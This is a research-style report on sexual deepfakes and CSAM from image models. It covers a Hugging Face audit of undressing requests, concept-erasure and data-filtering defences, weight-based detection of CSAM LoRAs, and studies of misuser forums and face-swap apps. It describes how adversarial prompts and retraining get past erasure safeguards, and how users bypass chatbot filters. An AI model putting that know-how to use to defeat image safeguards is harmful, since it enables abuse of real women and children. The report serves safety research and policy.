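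To find out what visitors ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image-editing Spaces on the platform for a week. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They sorted these with the AI model Gemma 4 and checked a portion by hand.

Of these requests, 73% were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% (about 655, or 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. The researchers judged that 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 53, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests concerned a recognisable public figure, so a filter for famous faces would have stopped very few of them.

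Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because, unlike others on Hugging Face, they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. That is reasonable for the platform's explicitly sexual Spaces, but the figure could be too high for its ordinary image editors. They deliberately recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they couldn't tell how many people had sent the requests. Someone who got an error message may have reworded the request several times, and removing exact duplicates wouldn't catch that. It is also unclear how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

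The visitors were not typical users of image editors. Anyone who wants to remove the background from a photo can do it in ChatGPT or on a phone, but someone whom ChatGPT has refused has a reason to try Hugging Face. Some of the 73% may therefore be displacement from services that refuse such requests. The experiment can't show how much, because nobody asked the visitors what they had tried before.

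### Who could have added a filter

Hugging Face's first public position was that people should report what they found. When journalists asked about the Civitai models in 2025, a spokesperson said the company's team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", as quoted in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. After pressure from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, the company changed its terms. Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action* reports that people who upload models must now take steps to reduce the risks.

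Hugging Face responded to the 2026 audit in comments to WIRED, which the Joint Economic Committee's letter summarises. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

AI Forensics disagrees. It recommends central filters on both the inputs and the outputs, and according to Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026), Bouchaud insists that the platform could easily run them. The truth may lie partly in what each side means by filtering the platform. A Space can contain almost any program, so a filter that understood every one of them would be very hard to build. A filter for the popular image editors is a much smaller job, and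 it could do a great deal of good. If all 655 of the requests to sexualise someone had reached a working model with no filter, all of them might have succeeded. With filters that had the 96.1% combined recall OpenAI measured for ChatGPT Images 2.0, about 26 would have. (Recall on these requests might well be different, since OpenAI's figure comes from a mixture of harms.)

Hugging Face could also test the apps instead of every request. In an August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII, and said the prototype had found Spaces that could. This answers part of the technical objection, because the tester only has to use the app as a visitor would. Hugging Face would have to repeat the tests, because a Space's creator can change it at any time. It would also have to decide what to do about general-purpose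 editors. If the Spaces built on the nine models behave as the models did, seven of them would fail. Deleting them all would take a useful tool from many people, so requiring a filter seems more sensible.

TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) points out that the platform, the model publisher, the app developer and the company that runs the model may all be different parties. Any of them could add a filter or assume that another party should. Most people who build Spaces are presumably hobbyists or researchers who wanted to show a model working and didn't think about moderation, which takes extra effort and spoils some harmless results.

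A visitor to a Space has no more control over the model than a ChatGPT user has. The Space's owner could refuse the visitor's requests or record them, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did with theirs. A developer that releases weights therefore leaves the choice of safeguards to whoever puts the model online next. Some of those people will choose better safeguards than the developer did, since a careful company can put a modern filter around a model that came with the 2022 checker. Of the Spaces that AI Forensics reviewed, 97% apparently had no added safeguards.

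## Can a safeguard be built into the model so that it survives release?

Training-data filtering and concept erasure are meant to make an image model unable to produce forbidden images, so that it stays safe even if a hobbyist puts it on a website without a filter. It is unclear how much of this protection lasts once someone retrains the model.

### Leaving pictures out of the training data

When OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, it removed sexual and violent images from the data. The company reported in 2022 that the filtered model drew fewer women. The filter had removed a disproportionate share of the pictures of women, probably because pictures on the web show women in sexual contexts more often, and perhaps because the filter was biased. OpenAI compensated by giving extra weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filter had made rarer.

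Stability AI spent 150,000 GPU-hours training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, a public benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from the old model and still found them in 417 from the new one.

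Some explicit pictures presumably slipped past the filter, but even a perfect filter would not be enough, because image models can combine things that appeared only separately in their training data. Imagen's menu offered animals in cowboy hats, and its training data can't have contained many photographs of those. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, point out that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may combine the two, even if the developer has removed all CSAM. The developer therefore also has to remove either the pictures of children or the pornography.

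One safeguard is to remove every picture of a person from the training data. OpenAI researchers tried this with an early model called GLIDE and afterwards couldn't get it to draw people. A model with that limitation is useless for most purposes. Child-safety organisations recommend the narrower step of removing images of children from any data set that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations.

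Creţu and colleagues tested how well this would work. They tried more than 20 ways of finding children in captioned pictures, and the best found 94%. If 5% of a billion pictures showed children, a detector that good would leave three million of them in the data. (The 5% is invented.)

They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and measured how hard it was to get a picture of a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for CSAM. Filtering helped a little. Someone who could only write prompts needed at most 12 for a high chance of success, though the children looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. After further training on pictures of children, the filtered models needed about as few prompts as the unfiltered ones, and the age gap shrank to two years. Further training could restore the ability to draw children even when the filter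 had missed no pictures of them. The filtered models also had trouble drawing playgrounds and were less likely to draw a young woman for "woman" or "mother".

Glasses are an imperfect stand-in, because a child in glasses is an easy combination and a harder one might take more prompts. The result about further training should still hold, since further training can supply whatever the filter removed. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none.

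### Erasing a subject from a finished model

Concept erasure avoids the cost of training a new model. Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), takes less than an hour and needs only the name of the subject to be erased. It trains the model to stop drawing the subject, using the model's own ability to draw it as a guide.

If a diffusion model predicts the noise in the same half-finished picture twice, once with a prompt and once with an empty prompt, the difference between the two predictions is the effect of the prompt. Image generators normally exaggerate this difference so that the picture fits the prompt better. ESD reverses it. The training target is

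$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{subject}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

The original model, whose weights, $\theta^*$, stay frozen, makes both predictions on the right for the same half-finished picture at the same noise level. The prompt is empty for $\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ and is the name of the subject, $c$, for $\epsilon_{\text{subject}}$. The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The developer trains a copy of the model, with weights $\theta$, until its prediction for $c$ comes close to the target.

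Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a picture consists of only two numbers. The frozen model predicts noise of (0.5, 0.2) with an empty prompt and (0.8, 0.1) with the forbidden one, so the forbidden prompt shifts the prediction by (0.3, −0.1). With $\eta = 1$, the target is

$$(0.5,\ 0.2) - 1 \times (0.3,\ -0.1) = (0.2,\ 0.3)$$

The forbidden prompt now shifts the prediction just as far in the opposite direction. With $\eta = 3$, the target is (−0.4, 0.5), a shift three times as large. With $\eta = 0$, the target would be (0.5, 0.2), and the model would treat the forbidden prompt as if it were empty.

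The formula comes from an aim about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues want a picture $x$ to become rarer the more clearly it shows the subject:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

$P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that $c$ describes the picture $x$. If the original model draws two pictures equally often, and $P(c \mid x)$ is 0.9 for the first and 0.01 for the second, the first becomes 90 times rarer than the second with $\eta = 1$ and 729,000 times rarer with $\eta = 3$. Bayes' rule and a standard result linking noise predictions to probabilities turn the division by $P(c \mid x)^\eta$ into the subtraction in the training target.

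In each of ESD's 1,000 training steps, the copy partly draws a picture of the subject, the frozen model makes its two predictions, and training nudges the copy towards the target. The developer also has to choose which weights to train. Cross-attention layers let the prompt influence the picture. Training only those layers removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and mostly preserves other painters' styles. But nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Gandikota and colleagues trained the other layers to erase it, because those affect the picture whatever the prompt.

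### What erasure does to other pictures

ESD reduced the 796 pictures with exposed body parts to 134, about a third of the number from Stable Diffusion 2.0. A higher $\eta$ erases more, but it also does more damage. To measure the damage, Gandikota and colleagues asked for pictures of ten ordinary kinds of object and checked how often a classifier recognised them:

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity erased | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
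|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from 1 to 10 removes about half of the nudity that was left, at almost five times the cost in other pictures.

The effects of erasure also depend on the subject. Erasing French horns almost eliminated them, but the share of other objects that the classifier recognised fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. Churches were harder to remove. The model often left out the crosses but drew the rest of the building, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures, down from 73.8%.

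*Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this damage to using the empty prompt as the target. The empty prompt describes nothing in particular, so moving "nudity" towards it also disturbs related ideas such as "person". The paper's method instead steers the model towards a specific replacement, such as the same person in the same scene with clothes on.

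The trade-off also appears outside diffusion models. *Obliviate* (2026) applies a similar target to models that build a picture piece by piece from tokens, as OpenAI's earlier GPT Image models did. A higher $\eta$ generally erased more but also reduced image quality more, and the loss of quality was much greater in some models than in others.

### Newer ways to erase

Later researchers have tried to erase more with less damage. One family of methods, closed-form edits, avoids gradual training. The cross-attention layers multiply the numbers for each word by a matrix. The developer calculates a new matrix that gives the forbidden word the output of a safe one while changing the output for other words as little as possible. The edit can take about two seconds.

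Another family of safeguards changes the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) paired 50 sexual prompts with five harmless versions of each. They trained a small network to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the encoder's output, and trained the encoder to make that impossible. If the image network receives the same information from both kinds of prompt, it should draw the same kind of picture. The training takes about five seconds.

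Reinforcement learning rewards good results instead of specifying the correct prediction at each step. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) has the model generate pictures from a few sexual prompts and uses a classifier to score how safe they are. A safety score alone could reward pictures of nothing in particular, so the reward also depends on how well each picture matches a cleaned-up caption and the description of a clothed person.

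Zheng and colleagues argue that many older erasure methods train on half-finished pictures unlike those the altered model later produces. Their method, OPSD-Erase, runs the altered model from noise and corrects it at every step it takes. The correction comes from a frozen copy of the original model, which receives a safe prompt. The training also includes harmless prompts, with the frozen copy's ordinary behaviour as the target, to limit the damage to harmless images.

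These three 2026 methods all did well against adversarial prompts, which researchers write or compute to get past a safeguard. The CLIP score in the last column measures how well pictures match ordinary prompts, and higher is better.

| Method and model | Unsafe pictures from adversarial prompts, before and after | CLIP score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OPSD-Erase, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 57.8–83.4% → 0–2.0% | 30.97 → 30.79 |
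| OPSD-Erase, Z-Image | 17.6–46.4% → 0–2.8% | 28.51 → 27.53 |
| TEA, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 92.6% → 1.1% (average) | 31.45 → 30.72 |
| TEA, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 42.8% → 7.5% (average) | 32.25 → 31.13 |
| ForceForget, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 63.2–100% → 0–0.4% | 31.33 → 30.53 |

The older methods mostly did worse than TEA in the same tests. Farashah and colleagues found that ESD still let through 32.6% on average and a closed-form edit 43.4%. The strongest alternative, another text-encoder method, did about as well as TEA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (1.2%) but let through 24.9% on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5.

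OPSD-Erase cut Stable Diffusion 1.4's share of unsafe pictures from 34.7% to 0.5% on ordinary prompts from I2P. Han and Li instead counted exposed body parts and reported a fall from 810 to 38. Of those 38, 28 were feet, bellies and armpits, leaving 10 serious failures, down from 435.

These percentages aren't a reliable way to rank the three methods. All three papers also tested an older method, ESD, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts from the same adversarial collection, and their results differ widely. Zheng and colleagues report that ESD let through 58.5%, Farashah and colleagues 45.6%, and Han and Li 3.7%. They may have used different versions of ESD, and the detector's threshold wasn't always the same. Whatever the reason, a one-point difference between the new methods is meaningless when results for ESD differ by more than 50 points.

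A low rate of unsafe pictures can also mean that the model no longer draws what the prompt describes. When Zheng and colleagues tried to erase seven kinds of harmful content from Z-Image at once, an ESD-style method left 1.3% of pictures unsafe and OPSD-Erase left 4.1%. But the ESD-style model's score for following prompts fell from 61.2 to 14.5, while the OPSD-Erase model still scored 55.2. When Farashah and colleagues erased celebrities, ESD produced a detectable face in only 66% to 74% of its pictures of them, so some of its apparent success came from drawing no face.

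TEA did better on this point. With ten celebrities erased, a face-recognition program identified them in under 1% of pictures, and nearly all the pictures still showed a face. The program recognised 100 other celebrities in 82.6% of their pictures, down from 89.8% with the original model. Erasure could help against deepfakes of famous people, but it can't protect private individuals, whose likenesses come from uploaded photographs.

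Editing is therefore an important test, but most erasure papers leave it out. Han and Li gave several erased models nude pictures to edit, with a prompt that asked for nudity. The older methods produced a safe picture less than 30% of the time, compared with 96.4% for ForceForget. Starting from a clothed picture, ForceForget was always safe, and the older methods were safe 59.2% to 93.8% of the time. The clothed results come from a single starting picture and a single prompt, so they are weak evidence about other photographs. But they show that a model can pass a test with typed prompts and still fail when someone supplies a picture.

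### When the user retrains the model

Adversarial prompts are a much weaker threat than retraining, but the term "white-box" can hide the difference. In the white-box tests that Farashah and colleagues report, the attacker has the model's weights and uses them to work out which prompts will succeed, but doesn't change the weights. Farashah and colleagues put retraining outside the scope of their work, as do Zheng and colleagues, and Han and Li don't include it in their main experiments.

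Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested the effect of further training that was not meant to restore the erased subject. They erased guns from Stable Diffusion with several methods, then trained each model on four pictures of a dog, as a hobbyist might do to get portraits of a pet. On the basic test, the rate at which guns appeared rose from 2% to 24% with ESD and from 0% to 6% with their own method, SHACE. Two other ways of teaching the model about the dog raised the rate less, to 6% and 10% with ESD and to 2% with SHACE.

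A released model can thus lose part of its protection without anyone meaning to remove it. Li and colleagues attribute this to certain attention heads, small units inside the attention layers. Fine-tuning leaves these heads nearly unchanged, and in an erased model they tend to drift back towards their original behaviour. If the erasure depends on changes to such heads, the drift undoes it. SHACE identifies the 30 most stable heads and makes its changes elsewhere.

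The evidence for this explanation is mixed. With no heads protected, the dog training raised the rate from 0% to 34%, so protecting some heads clearly helps. But protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, gave a rate of 4%, slightly better than SHACE's 6%. The scores move in steps of two points, which suggests that each came from 50 pictures, so that difference may be a single picture. Choosing the stable heads helped on one of the two adversarial tests, where SHACE let through 16% after the training and the alternatives let through about 40%.

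Deliberate retraining is harder to resist, because the new training data can contain the very thing that the developer erased. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor comparable methods offer any general guarantee against it. Creţu and colleagues suggest a demanding standard for judging such defences. They add up the time a misuser needs:

$$t_1 + t_2 \times Q$$

A hosted service can protect itself by forcing an attacker to make and check a very large number of pictures to have a high chance of success. For an open-weight model, the developer should aim to make adapting the model take about as long as training a new one from scratch. Current safeguards fall far short of this because existing adaptation methods are much faster.

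Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ESD could not be circumvented even by a user with access to the weights. The claim was reasonable as a contrast with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which a user could leave out, but it was wrong about retraining, which can restore an erased concept.

Erasure is still useful where users can't or won't retrain the model. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Civitai uses a form of it to prevent CSAM in its own web-based image generator. Erasure could also help with the unfiltered apps on Hugging Face, because a hobbyist would pass on the developer's safeguard without having to think about moderation, and visitors to the app couldn't retrain the model. For image editors, the erasure would also have to work when a visitor uploads a photograph.

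### Testing for illegal abilities without making illegal pictures

Developers and hosting platforms need to know whether a safeguard has worked and whether anyone has undone it. They would normally test this by prompting the model for the prohibited image, but generating CSAM is illegal in the United States, even as a test. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, notes that nobody reliably assesses third-party models for this risk before release.

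Suriyakumar and colleagues, a team from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, developed a test for LoRAs that produces no pictures. Their method, Gaussian probing, adds the LoRA to its base model and feeds in random noise without a prompt. As the model processes the noise, the auditor records numbers from inside the network but never converts the result into an image. The average of those numbers is a kind of fingerprint of the LoRA:

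$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\, \nu_j)$$

$\Delta$ is the LoRA, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ noise samples, and $H^{(t)}$ is the list of internal numbers at step $t$ of $T$. A simple classifier then compares the fingerprint with those of LoRAs whose purpose the auditor knows.

Gaussian probing works because fine-tuning on a certain kind of picture changes how the network responds even to pure noise. The researchers first checked this with 2,000 LoRAs they had trained themselves, half on harmless pictures and half on adult pornography. They then tested LoRAs made for CSAM, which they accessed through authorised organisations without handling any illegal images. The method identified all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev.

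A perfect score on so few examples doesn't rule out misses. Finding 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true recall of about 85%, and 74 out of 74 with about 96%, by the same reasoning as for clean pictures from a menu. The researchers warn against treating the result as near-perfect detection in real use.

False alarms may be a bigger practical problem. The test wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless LoRAs for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21% of those for FLUX.1-dev. If a platform screened 100,000 new LoRAs, of which 100 (an invented figure) were illegal, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean flagging about 999 harmless ones along with the 100, and a 4.21% rate about 4,200. The platform's staff can't settle a doubtful case by generating a picture, so they would have to look at the uploader's other files and descriptions or reject some harmless work, which a platform may well accept for something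 this serious.

An uploader might also try to disguise a LoRA. Suriyakumar and colleagues simulated this by making superficial changes to the files of adult-content LoRAs that didn't affect the pictures. A classifier that used the weights directly became worse at telling sexual LoRAs from harmless ones. Its score fell from 0.920 to 0.832 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), while the score for Gaussian probing rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943. A more sophisticated disguise might be harder to detect.

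According to the paper, the test detects whether somebody trained a LoRA directly on CSAM, but may miss a harmful ability that comes from combining several LoRAs or merging models. The researchers didn't test it on base models, so developers can't use it to determine whether a new model is safe to release. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, the July 2026 press release announcing the method, describes it more broadly, as showing whether a model can produce CSAM.

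*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) is a similar project by other researchers, supported by the UK AI Security Institute. In November, *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) still listed detecting such specialised models as an open problem, though it accepted that earlier work had shown it to be possible. Hosting sites want to screen models at upload, and a reliable test would also spare investigators from looking at the pictures.

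The developer of a base model can at least test the relevant abilities separately. If the model readily generates images of nude adults and can also generate images of children, the developer should assume that it can combine the two, without prompting it to do so. A model that has lost the ability to generate nudity is safer with respect to both child sexual abuse material and NCII, since both depend on that ability.

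### What one developer does before release

Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the open-weight FLUX models, has combined several of these measures. In the model card for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], an image editor released in 2025, the company said it had filtered sexual and other unsuitable content out of the initial training data. It also worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights online child abuse imagery, to remove known CSAM from the data for later training. Several rounds of fine-tuning then suppressed the model's ability to produce CSAM and NCII, including from uploaded photographs.

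Black Forest Labs also had outside testers try to obtain such pictures from successive versions, and reported that the released version resisted better than similar open-weight models. This is more than Stability AI did in 2022, when the first public Stable Diffusion relied on a removable checker. The tests with uploaded photographs are particularly valuable because the older erasure methods did so badly at editing. But the testers worked with prompts and pictures, so their results apply to the model as released, not to versions that others have retrained.

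## Which tools do people who misuse image models use?

Black Forest Labs can vouch only for the model it released, so the value of its safeguards depends on whether misusers choose such models and what they do with them. Some people run and retrain downloaded models. Others pay a website for a fake nude or install a face-swapping app. Nobody has a full count of these people, but researchers have studied the forums where they trade advice, the illegal images that analysts find, and the apps that anyone can install.

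### Tinkerers on 4chan, customers on Reddit

*Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compares discussions about making sexual images with AI on 4chan, where nearly everyone posts anonymously, and on Reddit. The researchers collected 282,154 comments from an archive of a long-running series of 4chan threads devoted to AI-generated non-consensual intimate images (NCII). They also collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI images, many of which show fictional characters. Both collections run from 9 June to 21 November 2025. The researchers worked only with text and didn't view or save any images.

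Two of the researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand. They recorded the writer's role (a teacher, say), what the writer was doing (perhaps asking for a picture) and any tools the comment mentioned. They used these examples to train a classifier for roles and actions, and to draw up keywords for finding tools. They then checked the automatic labels on another 200 comments with the F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of the applied labels that are correct:

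$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The score was 0.92 for tools, 0.85 for roles and 0.68 for actions. If precision and recall were equal, 0.68 would mean that about a third of the action labels were wrong and the classifier missed about a third of the real cases. Keywords work better for tools because a tool usually has the same name in every comment, whereas a comment about training a LoRA could come from either a teacher or a beginner. The study's counts of tools are therefore more reliable than its counts of requests.

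On 4chan, 13,834 comments mentioned LoRAs, while only 284 mentioned commercial nudification services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. On Reddit, 3,683 submissions (4.7%) mentioned such a service, and two thirds of those contained a referral link, which can earn the poster credits for more pictures. A newcomer to these Reddit forums is therefore likely to see an advertisement for a paid app, whereas people in the 4chan threads dislike paid apps and explain to newcomers how to run a model at home.

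The method may exaggerate this contrast, since the researchers searched Reddit only for commercial services. But they also report that the nudification model people named most often on 4chan was mentioned 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit. Adjusted for the number of comments on each site, mentions were about 16 times as common on 4chan. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes a similar division between X and 4chan. The institute found 5,745 direct links to commercial nudification sites on X, while 4chan users pointed each other to guides and downloadable software.

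Many people on 4chan have no particular skill, though. The classifier found 17,702 requests for somebody else to make a picture and 4,975 for tools or advice. The researchers counted only 62 picture requests that were fulfilled. That count is probably too low, because it relies on the weakest labels and misses pictures posted without a link to the request. Still, people whose requests are ignored have a reason to learn to make the pictures themselves or to pay for them.

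Some users do learn to make images. Among the few who posted under a name, 71 started out doing something else and later posted generated images, and 40 of those had exchanged comments with a teacher beforehand. Medeiros and colleagues think the teachers help people move from watching to making. Their case would be more convincing if they had also reported how many people talked to a teacher and never made anything.

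### What people on 4chan asked for

Of the tools requested on 4chan, 75% were for what the researchers call independent generation. LoRAs made up 37% and models 18%, and the rest were prompts and software for running models. The 75% somewhat overstates demand for running models at home, because prompts can also be used on hosted services and the "model" category includes Grok. The figure also comes from threads for people who want to do the work themselves. Someone satisfied with a paid app has little reason to ask for help there, so the figure can't be applied to everyone who misuses image models.

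Grok accounted for 12.9% of the model mentions (1,295 of 10,009), slightly more than Stable Diffusion at 11.7%. That is a surprisingly large share for a hosted chatbot, especially since data collection ended a month before Grok images flooded X. Medeiros and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were bypassing the safeguards of general-purpose models.

However, the keyword count shows only which tools people talked about, and nobody knows how many images came from each. One commenter may name Grok to recommend it, another to complain that it refused a request, and a third to argue about whether the law has changed anything. Someone running a model at home can make thousands of pictures without ever naming it.

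### Did Civitai's ban send people to 4chan?

Mentions of tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, after Civitai removed its models of real people in May. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that users displaced from Civitai may explain the rise. That is a reasonable guess, because people who had relied on Civitai for celebrity models needed another source, and some were re-uploading the models to Hugging Face at about the same time.

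The timing alone proves little, because the data begin on 9 June and contain no period before the ban. June's total also covers only 22 days, so unless the researchers adjusted for this, July's total would be 41% higher even if people had posted at a steady rate. The short June count can't explain why mentions fell again after August, but the release of a popular new model could explain both the rise and the fall. Stronger evidence would come from following particular models from Civitai to 4chan, or from showing that requests rose most for the celebrities whose models had disappeared.

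Also that spring, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing NCII on 28 April, and one of the best-known websites for sexual deepfakes closed on 5 May. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied the combined effect on 4chan and two unnamed sites. Their weekly figures began in November 2024, which gave them a baseline from before the events.

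For each section of a site that carried sexual deepfakes, they built a comparison out of the site's other pornographic sections:

$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_j w_j\, Y_{j,t}$$

$Y_{j,t}$ is the number of posts in section $j$ in week $t$. The weights $w_j$ can't be negative and add up to 1, and the researchers chose them to make the blend match the deepfake section as closely as possible before the events. The estimated effect is the gap between the real section and the blend afterwards. This method, which economists call a synthetic control, removes the influence of anything that affects all the sections alike, such as a holiday.

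4chan's board for sexual requests received about 3,294 more posts a week than its comparison. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86.1% asked for sexual fakes of real people. On one of the unnamed sites, the section for fakes gained 737 posts a week. On the other, the number of posts labelled "AI-generated" rose by about 103 a week, but the number labelled as fakes or celebrities did not clearly change. Posts did not fall by a statistically clear amount in any section.

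This is better evidence than the summer rise, but it doesn't settle the cause either. The increase on the site with 737 extra posts began in mid-March, before either event. The 4chan result had a p-value of 0.1, the lowest possible in a comparison of ten boards. More fundamentally, the blend can't correct for growth specific to AI pictures. As image models improved, fakes would probably have grown relative to other pornography even without the bill or closure. Civitai's ban also came in the same weeks.

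The increases are also probably too large for displacement alone to explain. The website that closed had collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. The section that gained 737 posts a week grew by more than five times that average. The old site was presumably busier towards the end, but its former users would still have had to become much more active to account for the increase. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also conclude that activity grew as well as moved.

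### How offenders make CSAM

For CSAM, the evidence points more clearly to downloaded models. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders, because the models run privately, accept any prompt and can be retrained on abuse images. The foundation's analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum in December 2025, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims.

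Members of these forums advise one another not to use hosted services such as Grok, because they fear that the provider will keep records that lead back to them. Some forums ban users who try. This suggests that logging deters some determined offenders from using hosted services, even though it has done little to deter the people who tagged @Grok in public. Forum members instead settle for models that experts estimate to be several months behind the best commercial ones, and the Internet Watch Foundation does not report that the fear of being traced makes them stop.

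People who discuss these tools on the dark web are likely to be unusually careful, so their habits may not be typical. Someone who misuses a chatbot on impulse probably never visits these forums. But not all forum users are careful. In January 2026 one user shared 16 images and said they came from Grok. The analysts judged three of them illegal under British law but couldn't confirm which tool had made them.

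In 2025 the charity assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Much of that rise is probably real, since video generation technology improved greatly over that time.

These counts cover only what the analysts found or received in reports, so they exclude pictures that stay on a private computer or travel through encrypted messages. Analysts also record an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so the most convincing fakes may be counted as photographs. The totals don't show which tools made the pictures. The statement about open models is based on offenders' discussions that analysts have seen, which are good evidence about those forums but weaker evidence about people outside them.

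Offenders' preferred tools may also change. The charity reports that some newer models can reproduce a particular child's likeness from a single picture, without a LoRA. If offenders switch to these models, tests that screen LoRAs, such as Gaussian probing, will catch less.

### Apps that need no skill

Many people who make sexual deepfakes are children. In South Korea, where thousands of sexual deepfakes circulated in 2024, more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. Few teenagers are likely to train a model when a website will make a deepfake for about a dollar.

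The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 such websites in March 2026. Together they had averaged more than 40 million visitors a month since December, though that figure presumably counts a person once for each site they visited. The institute could reach 163 of the sites from Britain, and only two of those properly checked that the user was an adult.

Ordinary-looking apps can do similar damage. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) collected 420 apps by searching Apple's and Google's stores for "face swap". Of these, 155 worked and let the user supply both the face and the body. The researchers tested each of the 155 with four pairs of AI-generated pictures of men and women with lighter and darker skin, each pair containing one picture of a clothed person and one of a nude body.

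They found that 109 of the apps (70%) completed all four swaps and so could produce NCII. Another 16 refused some of the swaps, and 30 refused them all. Eleven of those 16 completed only one swap. The person shown had darker skin in eight of these cases and lighter skin in three, so the filters may have worked less well for darker-skinned people. On Apple's store, 80% of the apps completed every swap, compared with 59% on Google's. The researchers suggest this may be because Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple has no specific rule.

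The 30 safe apps show that a filter is feasible. Filtering these uploads is also easier than moderating ChatGPT, because there is no prompt to interpret and one of the uploaded pictures is already nude. A standard nudity detector would catch most attempts of this kind, but it wouldn't help with an app that starts from a photograph without nudity.

None of the 155 apps' descriptions mentioned making nudes, and neither the descriptions nor the terms of service predicted which apps were safe, so an app store has to test the apps to find the unsafe ones. The stores have found it easier to act against apps that advertise nudification. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven after the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found them with search terms such as "nudify" and "undress". By June 2026,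 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's searches for such terms no longer brought up nudification apps in either store, but someone who searched for "face swap" could still find an app that does much the same thing.

According to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used to* (2026), which reproduces a report by the publication Indicator, people had downloaded the unsafe apps almost 60 million times from Google's store alone. Most of them presumably wanted the apps for harmless uses, such as putting a friend's face on a film poster. The number shows how many people have a usable tool within reach, but not how many have misused it.

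### What runs behind the apps

Little is known about which models nudification services use. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue writes that they are typically built on open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX. That is plausible, since an operator who has the weights doesn't have to get past a provider's filters. But the institute examined the websites' payment systems, traffic and hosting, and doesn't report identifying the model behind each one.

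Daffalla and colleagues don't name the models behind the face-swap apps either. They found that 81 of the 98 apps whose privacy policies discussed face data processed it on remote computers, and 17 on the phone. Most of these apps are therefore hosted services, and their developers could add a filter for every user at once. It is unknown whether the remote computers run the developer's own copy of a model or pass the pictures to another company's API.

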